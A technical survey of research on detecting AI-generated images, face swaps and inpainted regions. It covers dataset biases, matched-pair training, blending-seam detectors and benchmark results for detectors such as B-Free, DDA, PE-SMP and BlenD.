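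Detectors sometimes miss fakes because their threshold is in the wrong place. This happened to the detector PGC in one 2026 comparison. It classified only about half of the images correctly in tests on three related autoregressive generators, but its scores largely separated fakes from authentic images. Its average precision, which like AUC measures how well scores rank fakes above authentic images, was between 91% and 97%.

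*Real-Anchored Complementary Evidence for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) avoids the problem of learning one generator's pattern by training on authentic photographs alone. It also sets the threshold on a separate group of authentic photographs and keeps it fixed for every generator. This makes the authentic class the one with a learned definition, although an unusual photograph might then look suspicious. (Generator shift affects detectors for paintings too.)

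### Accidental clues in the training data

A detector can also learn to separate real from generated training images by how the files were compressed, rather than by any trace of generation. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) points out that in several widely used collections, every real image is a JPEG, while the generated ones are in a lossless format such as PNG. JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rounds off the detail in each, which leaves a faint grid that PNG compression does not. A network trained on such a collection can get a near-perfect score by classifying images with the grid as real and the rest as generated.

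A detector that treats the JPEG compression grid as a sign of authenticity will label a fake authentic once it has been saved as a JPEG, which many websites do automatically. It will also label a real photograph fake if the photographer exports it uncompressed.

Image size can work the same way. A generator usually produces images in one or a few fixed sizes, while photographs collected from the web come in many. Resizing everything to the same size before training may not help, because enlarging and shrinking leave different traces. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) showed that detectors trained on GenImage learn from both compression and size. Removing these two biases made the detectors much more robust to JPEG compression and changed how well they handled unfamiliar generators.

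The same bias can distort tests of detectors that were never trained on fakes. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, a reconstruction-based detector seemed to improve under strong JPEG compression only because of the file formats in GenImage. The real images had already been compressed once, so compressing them again changed them less than it changed the PNG fakes.

Differences in subject matter are harder to remove. If the authentic class consists of holiday photographs and the fakes are mostly fantasy portraits, a network can learn to recognize portraits. In *Redefining Generalization in Visual Domains*, Amanzadi, Dehghanian and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should test detectors on new subjects as well as new generators. They retrained several detectors on a varied set of 60,000 images. SSP scored 93% on GenImage but 60% on Chameleon, and AIDE scored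 89% and 60%. The team's own detector, which combines features from CLIP and DINOv2, scored 83% and 76%. Chameleon also differs from GenImage in its generators and image processing, so subject matter probably explains only part of these drops.

### Training on matched pairs

A developer can address all of these problems by making each fake from an authentic photograph. Two detectors from 2025, B-Free and DDA, use fakes made by reconstructing photographs from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes, with Stable Diffusion 2.1. For DDA, the model's autoencoder encodes each photograph and then decodes it. A picture of a dog on a sofa becomes a nearly identical picture.

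The training set then contains the photograph with label 0 and the reconstruction with label 1. Both show the same subject, so the network can't use it to tell them apart. If the developer also saves both images at the same size and compression, the main remaining difference is the generator's trace.

Cao and colleagues compared these two detectors with six others on seven benchmarks. To reduce the format bias, they compressed GenImage's fakes as JPEGs before testing. The table gives the average balanced accuracy.

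| Detector | Fakes used in training | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Stable Diffusion 1.4 images | 61.0% |
| NPR | Stable Diffusion 1.4 images | 61.9% |
| CNNSpot (the 2020 detector, retrained) | Stable Diffusion 1.4 images | 63.4% |
| UnivFD (retrained) | Stable Diffusion 1.4 images | 66.8% |
| Effort | Stable Diffusion 1.4 images | 68.4% |
| DRCT | Stable Diffusion 1.4 images | 70.9% |
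| Plain DINOv2 classifier | Reconstructed photographs | 87.4% |
| DDA | Reconstructed photographs | 88.1% |
| B-Free | Reconstructed photographs | 89.3% |

The plain DINOv2 classifier is almost as good as B-Free and DDA, which suggests that most of their advantage comes from the training pairs. Cao and colleagues also trained a detector based on CLIP, the model behind UnivFD, on the reconstructions. It averaged 87.5% on five of the benchmarks, while UnivFD averaged about 63%, which suggests that a better encoder isn't the whole explanation. The comparison isn't perfect, because the two detectors may also differ in how much of the encoder was trained.

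A detector trained on matched pairs learns the traces of the generator that made the reconstructions, and a generator with a different decoder may not leave those traces. On images from FLUX, a newer model, B-Free scored 65% and DDA 78%, while the plain DINOv2 classifier was at chance. Cao and colleagues then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to produce realistic images that their DINOv2 detector would miss, and added those images to the detector's training data. This raised the detector's average from 87.4% to 93.9%, but it still scored only 67% on FLUX.

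B-Free, too, is less accurate on the latest commercial generators. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) tested it on 33 generators absent from the study's own training data. B-Free's accuracy was 98.9% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 72.1% on GPT-Image-2 and 60.2% on GPT-Image-1.5.

### Should a detector ignore the subject?

Even with matched pairs, an encoder such as CLIP mainly encodes what a picture shows, because its pretraining rewarded that. Shuai, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Detectors Forget Forensics* that a detector relies on this content when the traces of forgery are weak, which they call "semantic fallback".

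Most of their evidence comes from face-forgery videos, where the content is a person's identity. They measured how much more similar features were between images of the same person than between images of different people. Training the encoder to detect fakes reduced this gap from 0.333 to 0.317 on familiar data but increased it on two unfamiliar collections, from 0.385 to 0.398 and from 0.392 to 0.413. Identity also made up a larger share of the features in misclassified samples.

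To fix this, the method subtracts part of the content. Suppose a feature list has two numbers, 3 for the subject and 1 for the trace. Removing 80% of the first leaves 0.6 and 1, so the trace now dominates. A real encoder doesn't separate the two so neatly, so the method estimates the main directions of content from a frozen copy of CLIP and reduces the features along them. Removing too much would also erase useful evidence.

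In a simple test on the unfamiliar face videos, this subtraction improved scores by less than two points, which only weakly supports the claim that content is a major cause of failure. The full method did better. On wholly synthetic images, Shuai and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 93.6% to 96.3%.

Wang and colleagues take a related approach, using a network that divides an image's features into general traces of forgery, traces of one generator, and content. During training, the network combines the general traces from one image with the generator traces and content from another, and the training penalizes any change in the classification.

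Other researchers treat content as useful. The spherical multi-prototype detector, published in November 2026, uses the subject of an image to choose which examples to compare it with. It has some of the highest scores so far, so a detector can evidently avoid semantic shortcuts without discarding all information about the subject.

### How public detectors perform as released

Most people who install a detector use it as its developers released it. In *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 16 public methods in 23 variants this way, without retraining and with a threshold of 0.5 throughout. They used samples from 12 datasets, which together hold about 2.6 million images from 291 generators. Four of the ten authors, including Dennis Ng, work at the detector company ScamAI.

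The best method, Community Forensics, averaged 75.0%, and the worst, CNNSpot, 37.5%. (A table in the paper gives the best average as 78.0%, after leaving out two variants.) Rankings varied so much between datasets that, for some pairs, a detector's rank on one barely predicted its rank on the other.

Ren and colleagues describe their samples as balanced, so guessing should score about 50%, yet UnivFD scored 0.2% on one dataset. Most likely, some datasets consisted mostly or entirely of fakes, in which case the "accuracy" is recall. CNNSpot's 37.5% would then be another example of the sink effect and wouldn't mean the detector is worse than guessing.

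Images from newer generators were much harder to detect. Average accuracy across all detectors was 87% for ProGAN and 73% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, but 24% for Midjourney v7, 21% for Flux Dev and 18% for Adobe's Firefly v4. A few detectors were still almost perfect on some recent generators.

The clearest difference between good and bad detectors was the variety of their training data. Community Forensics, which ranked first on eight of the 12 datasets, was trained on images from many generators. Ren and colleagues also describe it as a combination of five models, so they can't separate the effect of variety from that of combining models. The AIDE detectors are easier to compare because they share one design. On a dataset with 46 generators, the version trained on GenImage scored 54% and the version trained on ProGAN scored 5%.

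Some of Ren and colleagues' results contradict their conclusion that training data matters more than architecture. The DRCT detectors use two different networks, with each network trained on images from either of two versions of Stable Diffusion. On one set of diffusion images, changing the training data altered accuracy by 2 to 3 points, while changing the network altered it by 27 to 29. The AIDE versions differed much more in their training data than the DRCT detectors did. It seems safer to conclude that a detector needs both varied fakes in its training data and a suitable network.

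The study is a useful record of the detectors available for download at the time, but it is a limited guide to the best current methods because it omits B-Free, DDA and all the simple classifiers built on newer encoders such as DINOv3.

### The highest scores and what they measure

*Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the multi-prototype detector, PE-SMP. It uses the frozen Perception Encoder, one of the newer encoders that Zhou and colleagues had tested. The team noticed that fakes differ from photographs in a direction in the encoder's feature space that is partly consistent but also varies with the subject. For example, the shift from real to generated images of a bird is more like the shift for other birds than the shift for vehicles.

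PE-SMP therefore sorts its training images into 16 groups with similar content. For each group $i$, it learns a typical position for authentic images, $r_i$, and one for fakes, $f_i$. These positions are the prototypes. To score a new image with features $z$, it compares the angle to each prototype:

$$s(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{16} g_i \left[\, d(z, r_i) - d(z, f_i) \,\right].$$

The weight $g_i$ is larger for groups whose content resembles the image, and $d$ is the angle between two directions. A positive score means "fake". Suppose a picture of a bird has a weight of 0.9 for a group of animals and 0.1 for a group of vehicles. If it is 10 degrees closer to the fake prototype in the animal group but 20 degrees closer to the authentic one in the vehicle group, its score is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, and the detector classifies it as fake.

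After training only on photographs and Stable Diffusion 1.4 images, PE-SMP averaged 97.19% on seven benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Source of the fakes | PE-SMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GenImage | Eight generators, including the one used in training | 98.6% |
| Chameleon | Photorealistic images from online art communities | 96.1% |
| CommunityAI | Posts on AI-art sites | 96.7% |
| SocialRF | Social media posts found through AI-art hashtags | 95.0% |
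| WildRF | Hand-picked posts from Reddit, Facebook and Twitter | 98.3% |
| AIGI-Holmes | Ten recent generators, including FLUX | 99.7% |
| AIGI-Now | Nine recent generators, including GPT-4o and Nano Banana | 96.0% |

The prototypes mainly reduce false alarms. With them, average recall was 98.0% and the false-positive rate was 3.6%. A single layer on the same features detected slightly more fakes, 98.8%, but wrongly flagged 22.7% of the authentic images.

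The paper reports that PE-SMP beats the next-best detector by nearly 24 points, but PE-SMP's lead over the best published alternative is probably much smaller. The main comparison omits the DINOv3 classifier from Zhou and colleagues, whose published scores average 94.6% on the five benchmarks from GenImage to WildRF, compared with 96.9% for PE-SMP. Guo and colleagues trained their own single-layer classifiers on DINOv3, which averaged 64% and 70% over all seven benchmarks. Their scores may differ from Zhou's because the two teams used different versions of the encoder or features from different layers.

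The detector's accuracy also depends on its settings. With 64 groups instead of 16, accuracy on Chameleon fell from 96% to 74%, while average precision stayed above 99%. The detector still ranked the images well, but its fixed threshold no longer suited the scores. Guo and colleagues used the settings that did best in their trials on Chameleon. If they chose them for that reason, the Chameleon score is somewhat too favorable.

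These benchmarks test whether a detector can handle images from unfamiliar generators and images posted online. PE-SMP also withstands some image damage, with an accuracy on GenImage of 93% after strong JPEG compression and 86% after heavy blurring.

But all seven benchmarks test detectors on roughly equal numbers of authentic and wholly generated images, and none tests photographs with a small edited region. In a separate test, PE-SMP scored 67% on photographs that a network had enlarged and 79% on dark photographs that a network had brightened. In both cases, the network kept the content of a real photograph and changed only the details. GenImage and AIGI-Holmes also take their authentic images from ImageNet and MSCOCO, which predate the AI processing in current phones.

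Another possible weakness of the social media benchmarks is that an encoder pretrained on the web may have seen some of the test images, or others in the same style. The fakes in Chameleon and CommunityAI come from sites such as Civitai and Liblib, which Zhou and colleagues used to show how many generated images had entered web data. Prior exposure wouldn't make a detector less useful on similar images today, but it would make the scores a poor guide to how the detector will handle images from the next generation of models.

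None of the seven benchmarks lists a generator released in 2026. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* reports results on GPT-Image-2 for 12 detector configurations, some of them retrained for the study. The best reached 76.4%. PE-SMP was not among the 12.

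## Face swaps and the seam around the face

A face swap replaces only part of a photograph, so it has a boundary between new and old pixels that a wholly generated image lacks. Much of the research on detecting swaps uses that boundary. Most studies use video. Unless stated otherwise, their detectors score single frames, and the testers average those scores over each clip.

### How a program swaps a face

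A face swap combines two pictures. The source supplies the identity, and the target supplies everything else, including the pose, expression, lighting and background. *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping*, a survey by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), defines the task this way. If someone puts an actor's face on a guest in a party picture, the actor's portrait is the source and the party picture is the target.

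The program first finds the guest's face and its landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. It then uses the landmarks to crop the face and align it to a standard position.

The program then generates the new face. The original deepfake method trains one encoder on pictures of both people and a separate decoder for each. The encoder learns what the two have in common, such as pose and expression, and each decoder learns to rebuild one person's features. To put the actor's face on the guest, the program encodes the guest's face and decodes the result with the actor's decoder. It must be trained again for every new pair of people. Later programs such as SimSwap and Inswapper need only one portrait of the person whose face is being added. SimSwap passes the portrait through a face recognition network, which turns the person's identity into a list of numbers, and feeds that list into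 the generator.

The new face may be less sharp than the rest of the picture. The face-swap model Inswapper generates faces of only 128 by 128 pixels, so if the original face is 400 pixels wide, the program has to enlarge the new one to about three times its width. Some people then sharpen it with a face-restoration program such as GPEN.

The third step matches the colors. A simple method shifts the average red, green and blue values of the new face to those of the old one. If the new face has an average red value of 170 and the old one 150, the program subtracts 20 from every red value in the new face.

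Finally, the program blends the face into the picture with a mask $M$, which is 1 inside the face, 0 outside it and something in between along the edge:

$$I = M \cdot F + (1 - M) \cdot B.$$

Here $F$ is the new face, $B$ is the original picture and $I$ is the result. At an edge pixel where $M$ is 0.5, a face brightness of 180 and a background brightness of 120 give 0.5 × 180 + 0.5 × 120 = 150. If the mask is 0.75 on the face side of that pixel and 0.25 on the background side, the brightness falls from 180 through 165, 150 and 135 to 120, so a viewer sees a gradual transition instead of a sharp line.

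Better color matching and masks make the seam around a swapped face harder to see. The developers of Celeb-DF, a 2020 collection of celebrity swaps, generated larger faces, reduced the color mismatch and refined the masks, according to the paper on its successor, *Celeb-DF++* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025).

### The seam as evidence

Even a perfect color match can leave a measurable seam. Suppose the two pictures contain independent random noise, each with a typical size of 4 brightness levels. Where the program averages the pictures equally, the noise shrinks to $\sqrt{0.5^2 \cdot 4^2 + 0.5^2 \cdot 4^2} \approx 2.8$ levels, leaving a thin band of smoother pixels around the face. The texture may also differ across the seam, because a camera recorded one side and a network generated the other.

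*Face X-ray for More General Face Forgery Detection* (2019) introduced a detector that searches for this boundary directly. Its network predicts a map with the value $4M(1-M)$ at each pixel, where $M$ is the share of the pixel that comes from one of the two pictures. The map is 1 where the pictures contribute equally and 0 where only one contributes, so it shows a bright outline around a swapped face and is blank for an authentic photograph. A final layer uses the map to classify the image as authentic or manipulated.

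Face X-ray can learn from fakes made without a swap program, by matching the colors of two real faces with similarly placed landmarks and blending them. Trained only on these blends, it reached an AUC of 98.5% on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of altered face videos. A standard classifier trained on one of the collection's four methods, Deepfakes, scored 99.4% on that method but only 49.1% on another, FaceSwap.

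Most of the improvement came from the training images. The network behind Face X-ray, used as a plain classifier, scored 69.5% on the whole collection after training on Deepfakes and 94.5% after training on the blends. Predicting the map added another four points.

However, video compression easily damages the seam. In a separate test on FaceForensics++, Face X-ray's AUC fell from 87.4% on lightly compressed videos to 61.6% on heavily compressed ones.

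### Blending a face with itself

Two different people's faces rarely fit together well, so a network trained on blends of them can learn to recognize crude mismatches that a good swap wouldn't have. *Detecting Deepfakes with Self-Blended Images* (Shiohara and Yamasaki, 2022) made the training fakes subtler by blending a real face with an altered copy of itself.

Their program starts with two copies of one picture, picks one at random, and slightly changes its colors and sharpness. It also resizes and shifts the copy that will supply the face. Then it draws a mask around the landmarks, distorts and blurs the mask, and blends the copies with the formula above. Half the time it uses the mask at full strength, and otherwise at 25%, 50% or 75%. The result, a self-blended image, shows the same person with the same expression, but it may have a faint edge, features slightly out of place, or a face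 whose color or sharpness doesn't match its surroundings.

The other copy goes into the training set as the authentic example, so both classes show the same subject, as with the reconstructed photographs used to train DDA. This matters for faces because many detectors learn to recognize the people in the training videos instead of the manipulation, a problem that *Media Intelligence Platform* (2026) calls identity leakage.

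The detector trained on self-blended images, without any generated faces, reached an AUC of 99.6% on FaceForensics++ and 93.2% on Celeb-DF. When Shiohara and Yamasaki trained the same network on blends of two people, its AUC on Celeb-DF was 69.4%. The self-blended version reached only 72.4% on DFDC, which contains many compressed and noisy videos.

Without the changes to color and sharpness, the score on Celeb-DF fell to 70.7%, and without the resizing and shifting it fell to 85.3%. The "seam" that such a detector learns therefore includes differences between the face and its surroundings as well as the line where they meet.

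When a model generates the whole image, the method has few cues to use. Its AUC was 69.1% on StyleGAN faces mixed with real portraits.

### Do other detectors use the seam too?

Shiohara and Yamasaki trained their detector to find blending. Most newer detectors instead learn from the actual fakes in FaceForensics++, and could in principle use any difference between those and real videos. Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2026), in *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis*, propose that they mostly learn to find blending anyway. (Alpha blending is the technical name for mixing pixels with the formula above.)

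The team first took nine video collections and replaced all the fakes with self-blended images, which were made from the real videos and contain no output from a face generator. A detector that relied only on generator traces should have scored near 50%. But GenD and ForAda, two detectors trained on FaceForensics++ without any self-blended images, had mean AUCs of 97.6% and 97.4%. A third detector, FS-VFM, scored 90.6%.

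The second experiment tested whether blending also matters for detecting actual face swaps. The researchers trained a network on 720 real and 2,880 fake samples from FaceForensics++ and measured its mean AUC on 15 test sets. They then added 720 self-blended images to the training data, labeled either real or fake.

| Training data | Mean AUC on 15 test sets |
|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ alone | 89.3% |
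| With self-blended images labeled real | 82.8% |
| With self-blended images labeled fake | 91.1% |

Labeling the self-blended images as real teaches the network that a blended face can be authentic. With this labeling, the AUC fell on all 15 sets, and networks built on two other encoders, CLIP and DINOv3, showed the same effect in validation. This is the paper's strongest evidence because it shows that removing the blending cue makes a detector worse at finding actual fakes.

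But an AUC of 82.8% is still far above the 50% expected from guessing, and the network kept about five-sixths of its original margin over that baseline. It may have used generator traces or errors in the face, or it may have learned to tell the blending in FaceForensics++ from the artificial kind. The experiment can't separate these explanations, so it shows that blending is an important cue but not whether it is the main one.

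The third experiment used no AI-generated content. The team took 178 real videos from Celeb-DF, brightened the face and pasted it back with either a sharp or a blurred edge. They also brightened whole frames in the authentic class so that detectors couldn't identify the fakes by brightness alone. With a sharp edge, a 10% change in brightness was enough for GenD to separate the two classes with an AUC above 96%. Two other detectors, Effort and ForAda, reached about 80% and 78% with the same change, and about 98% with a 20% change.

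With a blurred edge, GenD needed a 60% change to do as well. Real swap programs usually blur the mask, so the result for sharp edges exaggerates how easily these detectors would find a careful swap. That result is more worrying for ordinary photo editing, because someone who selects a face in shadow and lightens it could create the same kind of edge, and under the meaning rule that picture is authentic. The experiment reports only AUCs, so it doesn't show how often a detector would label such a picture fake.

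FS-VFM's AUC, by contrast, leveled off near 75% even when the face was twice as bright, with either kind of edge. Yet it averaged 90.0% on 15 collections of actual fakes, almost the same as GenD's 90.4%, so a detector can evidently do well without being so sensitive to a pasted edge. Its developers first trained it without labels to represent faces in general. This may have given it other cues, but Yermakov and colleagues don't identify them. Its 90.6% on self-blended images suggests that it also uses blending to some extent.

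The hypothesis may also be too narrow in covering only alpha blending. The team repeated the first two experiments with Poisson blending, which adjusts the colors of the whole inserted region to fit its border, and Laplacian blending, which merges coarse and fine detail over different widths. GenD still scored 97.7% and 95.1% on these self-blended images. Labeling them as real reduced the mean AUC to 88.2% and 87.3%, a smaller drop than the one to 82.8% with alpha blending. The detectors seem to respond to compositing in general, although alpha blending had the largest effect on how well they found actual fakes.

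### A detector trained without fakes

If blending is the signal that carries over between collections, self-blended images should be better training material than most collections of actual fakes. Yermakov and colleagues tested this by training the same network on five video collections, first with each collection's own fakes and then with self-blended images in their place. The table shows the mean AUC on the other collections.

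| Source of the real videos | Trained on the collection's fakes | Trained on self-blended images |
|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | 88.8% | 87.6% |
| DeepSpeak v1 | 82.0% | 90.7% |
| Face Forensics in the Wild | 81.5% | 91.7% |
| Celeb-DF++ | 74.5% | 89.6% |
| DeepSpeak v2 | 67.6% | 90.0% |

The network trained on DeepSpeak v2's fakes scored 99.6% on that collection, so it had learned something that didn't transfer. FaceForensics++ is the exception, which fits the hypothesis because its fakes already contain many blended edges.

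The team then built a detector called BlenD by training the Perception Encoder, from the same encoder family that PE-SMP uses, on 25,000 varied real images and self-blended versions of them. Training adjusted only about 106,000 of the network's 316 million weights. BlenD averaged 91.3% on 15 collections. The original self-blending detector from 2022 averaged 81.2%, but it used an older network and only the real videos from FaceForensics++.

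BlenD leads GenD by less than one point overall, and it did worse on Celeb-DF, where it scored 90.0% and GenD scored 95.8%. Fakes also played a small part in BlenD's development, because the team used 4,474 fake videos to choose the best version of the network. Those videos came from four of the collections that also supplied test videos, but none of them were used in the test.

Averaging the scores of BlenD and FS-VFM raised the mean AUC to 94.0%, more than either achieved alone. This suggests that they make different mistakes, as one would expect if FS-VFM relies less on the seam.

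### Why statistics of the whole image are weak

In a typical swap, most pixels are genuine. If the face covers 5% of a picture and has 20% less fine detail than a camera would record, the difference averaged over the whole picture is only 1%, which is easily lost among the ordinary differences between photographs.

*A Generalizable and Explainable Framework for Synthetic Video Detection* (Shanu, Kumar and Singh, 2026) describes a program that measures how sharply brightness and color change between neighboring pixels, and how those patterns change from one frame to the next. The program then counts how often each digit from 1 to 9 is the first digit of a measurement. These counts and the overall strength of the changes make up 800 numbers per video, which the program passes to a small classifier.

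The classifier's AUC was between 0.94 and 0.99 on three collections of wholly generated video, but 0.717 (71.7% on the scale used above) on FaceForensics++ and 0.624 on Celeb-DF. At the researchers' thresholds, it also wrongly flagged about 70% of the real videos in FaceForensics++ and 76% of those in Celeb-DF.

Shanu and colleagues attribute the gap to the number of generated pixels, which they call the pixel-mass hypothesis. Dilution by genuine background pixels probably explains part of the gap, but one of their results counts against it as the full explanation. They obtained the AUC of 0.717 on FaceForensics++ after adding another 800 numbers measured on the face alone, with the background removed. If dilution were the only problem, those numbers should have helped much more.

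They suggest that the face crop didn't help because a swap transplants real pixels from another person. Some older graphics-based methods do this, but in a deepfake an autoencoder or a GAN generates the face. A more likely explanation is that this statistic isn't sensitive to such faces, especially after blending and video compression.

A different measurement shows a similar gap, even on images cropped to the face. *GLID* (Yang and Liu, 2026) divides each face into 256 patches and uses a frozen encoder, with no training on fakes, to estimate how many independent ways the patches' features vary. This measure alone had an AUC of 79.1% on wholly generated faces and 55.1% on swaps. However, a CLIP-based detector that Yang and Liu trained on FaceForensics++ did better on swaps (91.5%) than on generated faces (73.1%).

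Face-swap detectors usually crop the image to the face before analyzing it. This removes most of the genuine pixels, but the detector never examines a face that the cropping program misses. *Media Intelligence Platform* lists missed faces among the common causes of poor results.

### Results on newer swap programs

Fewer studies test newer face-swap programs than their publication dates suggest. Celeb-DF++ came out in 2025, but its eight swap methods all use autoencoders or GANs, and those with a listed publication date are from 2023 or earlier. In the comparison by Yermakov and colleagues, six detectors had a mean AUC of 89.5% on these swaps. On face swaps in RedFace, a 2025 collection of still images, the same detectors averaged 87.4%, and GenD reached 99.6%.

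Yang and Liu's 91.5% is an average over six sets of swaps, including four made with newer programs such as SimSwap and Inswapper. Those four contain only 39 to 46 fakes each. They also come from the same kind of footage as the training data, which probably makes them easier to detect.

Detectors did worse in the largest test on still images, *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (2025). Pirogov and Artemev, who work for Sumsub, a company that sells identity checks, used SimSwap and Inswapper to make more than 500,000 swaps from three collections of portraits. They ran six public detectors as released, and three had AUCs between 52% and 57% on each program's swaps.

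The self-blending detector was the best of the six on SimSwap, but its score depended heavily on what happened to the picture afterwards.

| Treatment of the fakes | AUC on SimSwap | AUC on Inswapper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 75.9% |
| JPEG compression at quality 75 | 85.5% | 63.9% |
| Sharpening with GPEN | 77.7% | 72.4% |
| Shrinking to at most 128 pixels | 38.6% | 33.5% |

An AUC below 50% means that the shrunken fakes usually scored lower than the real photographs. Shrinking averages neighboring pixels, which removes much of the fine detail at the seam. But the researchers seem to have shrunk only the fakes. The test is realistic for a fraudster who deliberately shrinks a picture, but it doesn't show how the detector would perform if a website shrank every picture.

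Even before any such treatment, a threshold of 0.5 worked poorly on the SimSwap test images. The self-blending detector classified only 69.7% of them correctly, although its AUC was 95.5%.

Newer swap methods use diffusion models, and detector results for these are even scarcer. *DiffSwap++* (2025) describes one such method and argues that its swaps avoid the artifacts and implausible face shapes of earlier programs. It reports how people rated the swaps for identity, expression and pose, but doesn't test them on detectors.

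### Swaps that leave no seam

A model can also swap a face by regenerating the whole picture. This pastes nothing into the original pixels, so it leaves no blended edge for a detector to find. "Face X-ray" (2019) acknowledged that its method might fail on entirely synthetic images, but at the time considered it unlikely that anyone could generate a realistic image with a chosen background without blending. Editing models that redraw a photograph from a written request have since made this easy.

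Yermakov and colleagues provide the best available evidence on how much the paste step matters. They compared methods in DeepSpeak v2, a 2025 video collection, that paste the altered region back into the frame with methods that don't. Only FaceFusion swaps faces, while the others animate a face or change its mouth. The table gives the mean AUC of six detectors.

| Method | Pastes the region back? | Mean AUC |
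|---|---|---|
| Diff2Lip | Yes | 89.8% |
| FaceFusion | Yes | 80.7% |
| LatentSync | Yes | 78.1% |
| HelloMeme | No | 69.7% |
| MEMO | No | 68.4% |
| LivePortrait | No | 60.9% |

Diff2Lip is a useful comparison because it generates the new content with a diffusion model but then pastes it back. BlenD detected it with an AUC of 98.0%, so a fake made with a modern generator can still be detected if the last step leaves a seam. But the methods differ in many other ways, and six are too few to isolate the effect of pasting. LivePortrait also has an optional stitching step, so its place in the table depends on how DeepSpeak used it.

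On the still images in RedFace, the gap was larger. The six detectors averaged 87.4% on face swaps but 46.8% on entirely generated faces. GenD was nearly perfect on the swaps but scored 23.9% on the generated faces, so it usually gave them lower fake scores than it gave real faces. BlenD reached 71.5%.

A swap made by regenerating the picture still leaves traces. Every pixel has passed through a generator, so methods for detecting wholly generated images may work where a seam detector fails. General-purpose chat models are another option, since they can classify a face without any training on seams. In *Beyond Generation* (2026), GPT-5.2 classified faces from recent image generators with a mean accuracy of 78.8%, and GPT-4o with 58.3%, though these images aren't known to include swaps.

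None of these studies separately measures how well detectors find swaps that an editing model made by redrawing the whole photograph. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) compared five editing models on celebrity portraits and found that Nano Banana and Flux.1 Kontext Pro were best at keeping the person recognizable, but it did not run any detectors on the results.

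## Repainted regions inside a real photograph

Inpainting fills a marked region of a photograph with generated content. It can remove a stranger from a beach or turn a dog on a bed into a cat. As in a face swap, the visible change stays inside the marked region, but many inpainting programs also slightly alter every other pixel. Several leading detectors rely mainly on these slight alterations, and they miss most small edits when a program leaves the rest of the photograph unchanged.

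### How inpainting works

Latent diffusion models inpaint in three steps, as Doi, Itier and colleagues explain in *DinoLizer* (2025). First, the encoder compresses the whole photograph into a code. The model then regenerates the part of the code under the mask, guided by the text prompt and the code for the surroundings. Finally, the decoder turns the complete code back into pixels.

Even if the code for the sky above the beach stays exactly the same, the sky in the finished picture comes from the decoder and not from the camera. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, explain what this autoencoder round trip removes. The code is too small to store the random noise of a camera's sensor, so many slightly different photographs have almost the same code. If training rewards the decoder for a small squared error, its best output is roughly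 the average of all the photographs that fit the code:

$$\tilde{x} \approx \mathbb{E}[x \mid z].$$

Here $x$ is the original photograph, $z$ is its code and $\tilde{x}$ is the decoder's output. Suppose four photographs of a gray wall share one code, and the brightness of one pixel is 96, 98, 102 and 104 across the four. The decoder returns 100 every time, so the variance falls from 10 to zero. The same happens at the neighboring pixels, so the wall loses its fine grain.

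This argument is approximate, because developers also train autoencoders to produce images that look sharp, so the decoder adds some texture that was not in the original. But measurements support it. With the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, reconstruction error increased with the amount of fine detail in a photograph (correlation 0.94), and the newer SDXL and FLUX.1 gave almost the same result. In standard inpainted images, 43% of the total change in pixel values was outside the mask.

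The traces also differ between autoencoders. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) reports that a real photograph takes on the high-frequency features of whichever generator's autoencoder processes it.

A program can keep the background unchanged by pasting the original pixels back outside the mask. *TGIF* (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early dataset that separates these "spliced" images from "fully regenerated" ones, in which every pixel comes from the decoder.

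### Restoring the original background

Nebioglu and colleagues used this difference to find out what detectors respond to. They assembled 30,000 sets of three images: a real photograph, a standard inpainted version, and a copy of that version with the original background restored. The two edited images contain the same generated content. The photographs show faces, streets, indoor scenes and everyday objects. All the images were saved as JPEGs in the same way, so that detectors could not identify the fakes by file format.

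The table shows results for six of the 16 detectors tested. Each accuracy is for equal numbers of real and fake images. The two commercial tools, Hive and Sightengine, were tested on 1,000 images each. Corvi2023 looks for patterns in an image's frequencies.

| Detector | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, background restored | Recall, standard | Recall, background restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDA | 97.6% | 58.4% | 97.9% | 19.5% |
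| B-Free | 97.4% | 81.1% | 97.5% | 64.9% |
| Corvi2023 | 94.2% | 55.4% | 89.0% | 11.4% |
| Sightengine | 92.6% | 55.5% | 86.2% | 12.0% |
| Hive | 91.4% | 54.8% | 83.4% | 10.2% |
| UnivFD | 55.2% | 55.0% | 15.9% | 15.4% |

Nearly all of the lost accuracy comes from missed fakes, since the detectors rarely flagged real photographs as fake. UnivFD's accuracy barely fell, but only because it had already missed most of the standard versions.

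Hive and Sightengine flagged most of the standard versions, which show the same scene with the same generated patch. That is hard to explain if, as they might argue, they mainly look for images that a model generated entirely, and a photograph with one small generated patch should count as authentic.

Common editing tools can also restore the original background, so a person who just wants a clean edit can evade a detector without trying to. Photoshop's Generative Fill keeps the original pixels outside the edit, and two popular open-source tools, Diffusers and Automatic1111, offer this as an option. On unmodified output from these three programs, Corvi2023's accuracy was between 57% and 58%, and B-Free's was about 82%.

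### Background, content or seam?

Restoring the background also creates a seam and mixes camera pixels with decoder pixels, and either could have affected the detectors' results. To separate the possible causes, Nebioglu and colleagues made versions of the images with different combinations of generated content, a background passed through the autoencoder, and a seam. The table shows how often Corvi2023 classified each version as fake.

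| Version | Generated content | Autoencoded background | Seam | Called fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | No | No | No | 1% |
| Real photograph after an autoencoder round trip | No | Yes | No | 91% |
| Inpainted image with the real content put back inside the mask | No | Yes | Yes | 88% |
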